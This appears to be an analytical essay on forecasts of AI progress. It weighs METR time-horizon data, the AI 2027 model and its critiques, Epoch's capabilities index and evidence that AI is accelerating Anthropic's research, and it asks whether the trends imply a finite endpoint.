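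AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. This answers the nanosecond example well. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes. Running the 10 per cent rule backwards gives a doubling time of 16 years at that level, and an endpoint more than 160 years away.

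The endpoint still depends on two poorly known numbers, the length of the first doubling and the percentage by which each later doubling is shorter than the one before. Lifland and Jurkovic's 80 per cent range for the first doubling was 2.5 to 9 months, which puts the endpoint 25 to 90 months away if the reduction is 10 per cent. Their original model had no range for the reduction. With a 4.5-month first doubling, a reduction of 8 per cent would put the endpoint 56 months away, and one of 15 per cent would put it 30 months away.

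The main argument that each doubling of the time horizon will take less time than the last is conceptual. An AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is possible at some finite level of capability, the horizon must eventually outgrow any exponential. Lifland, who wrote this part of the reply, adds that long tasks share skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks should take less new ability than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks. Titotal doubts this, because language models learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short tasks.

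Even if the argument about infinite horizons is right, it doesn't show when the curve starts to bend. The infinity would also be only in the unit of measurement. Human working time can no longer rank AI systems once they can do everything people can, but their abilities would still be finite. METR's original paper makes the same point. Lifland's own guesses don't support a constant 10 per cent either. He estimated that each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last for horizons between hours and weeks, and about 30 per cent less between weeks and years.

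Correcting one bug identified in titotal's critique moved the forecast's median by about nine months. This and other corrections together moved Lifland's median on the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029.

The replacement, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), keeps the shrinking doublings, with a median reduction of 8 per cent, but measures them in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) instead of months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite at a particular amount of effective compute, which is reached later if investment or chip production slows. The model treats AI's help with research separately. In its last stage, capabilities level off at the limits of intelligence, so they never become infinite.

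The new model predicted a superhuman coder in 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the old one. Forecasts have since moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### Three models and an endpoint

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Because the three periods overlap and end at the same time, these figures fit either acceleration towards an endpoint or a single switch around 2024 from a slow exponential to a faster one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of about four months, which is longer than 89 days.

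Three models are enough to calculate an endpoint. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes in February 2025, after 4.1 doublings averaging 5.7 months each. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025, after another 2.4 doublings averaging 3.7 months each. If every doubling is shorter than the last by the same percentage, these figures give a reduction of about 12% per doubling and an endpoint in December 2027.

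METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. The table shows the calculation repeated for both ends of this interval, with the other two models' values unchanged. It also includes the corrected value of about 4.9 hours that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data file in October 2026.

| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | Doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Endpoint |
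|---|---|---|
| 170 minutes (lower limit) | 6.0 months | none |
| 294 minutes (corrected value) | 3.9 months | May 2028 |
| 320 minutes (January 2026 value) | 3.7 months | December 2027 |
| 729 minutes (upper limit) | 2.5 months | July 2026 |

At the lower limit, doublings were slowing slightly, so there is no endpoint, and at the upper limit the endpoint has already passed. The real uncertainty is somewhat smaller, because the models attempted many of the same tasks, and an unusually easy set would raise all their horizons together. Even so, correcting one horizon by 8 per cent moves the endpoint by five months.

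The time horizons of newer models are even less certain. In METR's suite, 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of them. Claude Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, has a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Depending on the true value within that interval, the latest doubling time could be anything from 20 days to 21 months. Since May 2026, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

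This ceiling matters because a curve with an endpoint differs little from an exponential while horizons are short. The next table compares measured 80% horizons with Lifland and Jurkovic's two main curves. It counts from March 2025 and leaves out the extra speed-up from AI's help with research.

| Model | Constant 4.5-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter | Measured (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
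| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 51 minutes | 54 minutes | 49 (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 60 minutes | 65 minutes | 66 (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 82 minutes | 95 minutes | 70 (27–170) |

Both curves fit the data. By March 2027 they should reach 10 and 38 hours, but 38 hours is well beyond what the suite can measure.

An earlier check gives weaker evidence against the shrinking curve than it seemed to. In August 2025, *tdko's shortform* noted that the graph published with *AI 2027* showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes. But titotal had already found that this graph didn't come from the forecasting model, and Lifland agreed that it wasn't representative, so the missed prediction counts against the graph more than against the 10 per cent rule.

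METR reports that an exponential fits the time horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbola does. But on a simple hyperbola each doubling takes half as long as the last, so this result doesn't rule out a slower acceleration in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data and found that they fit almost equally well, although by 2030 one gives an infinite time horizon and the other gives only a few months.

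### Errors in the unit of measurement

Some errors in the time horizon don't affect an endpoint. If every human time were twice METR's estimate, every horizon would double, but the doubling times would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertain human times and for people who failed at a task. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The paper couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks. Such a difference in skill could change the doubling time, because the error would grow with task length.

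Doublings may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks without assuming that doubling the time a task takes humans always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. It found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

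Part of the fast pace since 2024 comes from starting with models whose horizons were only a few minutes, where doublings are easier. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that range, and the 2.4 doublings from it to Opus 4.5 were harder than most of the 4.1 before them. They still took less time each, which suggests that underlying ability did improve faster in 2025.

A faster pace could be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) attributes it to the growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Companies could increase spending on this quickly while it was a small share of their computing budget, but not once it became a large share. The post therefore predicts that slower growth will return in 2026 or 2027.

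*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results and adds longer, more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

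### Epoch's index and the speed-up at Anthropic

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, the research institute that publishes it, says in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. The pace has been roughly steady since. Lifland treats steady growth on this index as the counterpart of a constant doubling time in METR's series. On that reading, if progress were approaching an endpoint, the number of points gained per year would keep rising, and the single increase in 2024 isn't enough to show that.

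The rate of improvement may have increased a second time, in unreleased models. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the estimate from Anthropic's benchmark index as 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 allows for other uncertainties.

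Including unreleased internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but that the internal models make this reading hard to sustain.

This is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI speeds up its own improvement. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If that estimate is right, AI use alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Anthropic's researchers still use the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence.

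Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful, and METR says its own researchers are unsure how to interpret it. The index also covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, Rodriguez describes the internal scores as a line that suddenly became about twice as steep around October 2025. Even if this doubling of the pace were well established, it wouldn't show whether there is an endpoint, because a single increase from one to two fits two patterns. The pace could double with each equal gain in capability, or it could rise by the same amount each time. As with milestones, only the first pattern leads to an endpoint.

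The AI Futures model has a similar condition for the period after AI takes over research completely. Better AI researchers choose better experiments, but good ideas become harder to find, and doubling times keep getting shorter only if the first effect is stronger. In the model's simulations, outcomes range from superintelligence within months to a speed-up that fades until more computing power is available.

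### Pedersen's Tuesday

Cam Pedersen did fit a hyperbola to several measures of AI progress, partly as a joke. Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, used five series:

- scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge
- the number of tokens (pieces of text) a dollar buys from a model
- the intervals between major model releases
- the number of research papers on "emergent" AI behaviour in the previous 12 months
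- the share of code written by the AI assistant Copilot

His formula was k/(t\* − t) + c, with a separate k and c for each series and one shared endpoint.

When Pedersen minimised the total error, the best endpoint was always the latest date he allowed. A hyperbola whose endpoint is very far away is almost a straight line, and straight lines fitted most of the data well. He then looked for series that fitted best at a finite date and found only one, the count of papers, which gave a Tuesday in 2034. Without that series, the best endpoint is again the latest date allowed. After a reader found errors in three MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond.

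The count of papers isn't good evidence of a singularity either, because his test compares a hyperbola with a straight line and not with an exponential, so any series that curves upwards can pass. The slope of an exponential with growth rate g grows at the rate g, while the slope of the hyperbola grows at the rate 2/(t\* − t). The two rates are equal when t\* − t is 2/g. If the number of papers doubled every year, g would be 0.69, and the curve in the middle of the record would bend like a hyperbola ending 2.9 years later, even though an exponential has no endpoint.

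Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerates. His data don't establish that the rate of improvement is constant. MMLU scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so they have to flatten. He also took the logarithm of tokens per dollar, which turns exponential growth into a straight line. He had only two data points for Copilot's share of code, and any curve with two adjustable numbers fits two points perfectly. Of his five measures, the release intervals are the most like a milestone list, and they showed no finite endpoint.

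### Forecasts that need no singularity

A forecast of a particular capability needs a threshold and a growth rate. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimates that if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 170 days, AI will take about four years to reach 80 per cent reliability on month-long tasks. GPT-5 could manage 25-minute tasks at that reliability, and a working month is about 400 times as long, or 8.6 doublings.

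If each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before, the four years would fall to 2.8. A constant doubling time of 89 days, METR's figure, would reduce them to 2.1. This forecast therefore depends more on the current doubling time than on whether the curve has an endpoint.

Titotal drew six curves through METR's data, without endorsing any of them, and calculated when each would reach the two thresholds for a superhuman coder.

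| Curve | 1.5-month tasks | 10-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* curve, including AI's help with research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration with no endpoint | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at the pace since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve that soon levels off | never | never |

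The top two curves looked unrealistic by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Reaching 1.5 months by the middle of the year would have required almost eight doublings in about five months. Both ordinary exponentials still reach ten-year tasks by 2035. With a constant doubling time of four months, the horizon grows eightfold every year, so a 12-hour horizon grows to about three working years in three years.

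Such a horizon might not mean the same thing in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where tasks are messier than those in METR's suite. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could handle with 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. Naam says the gap is widening.
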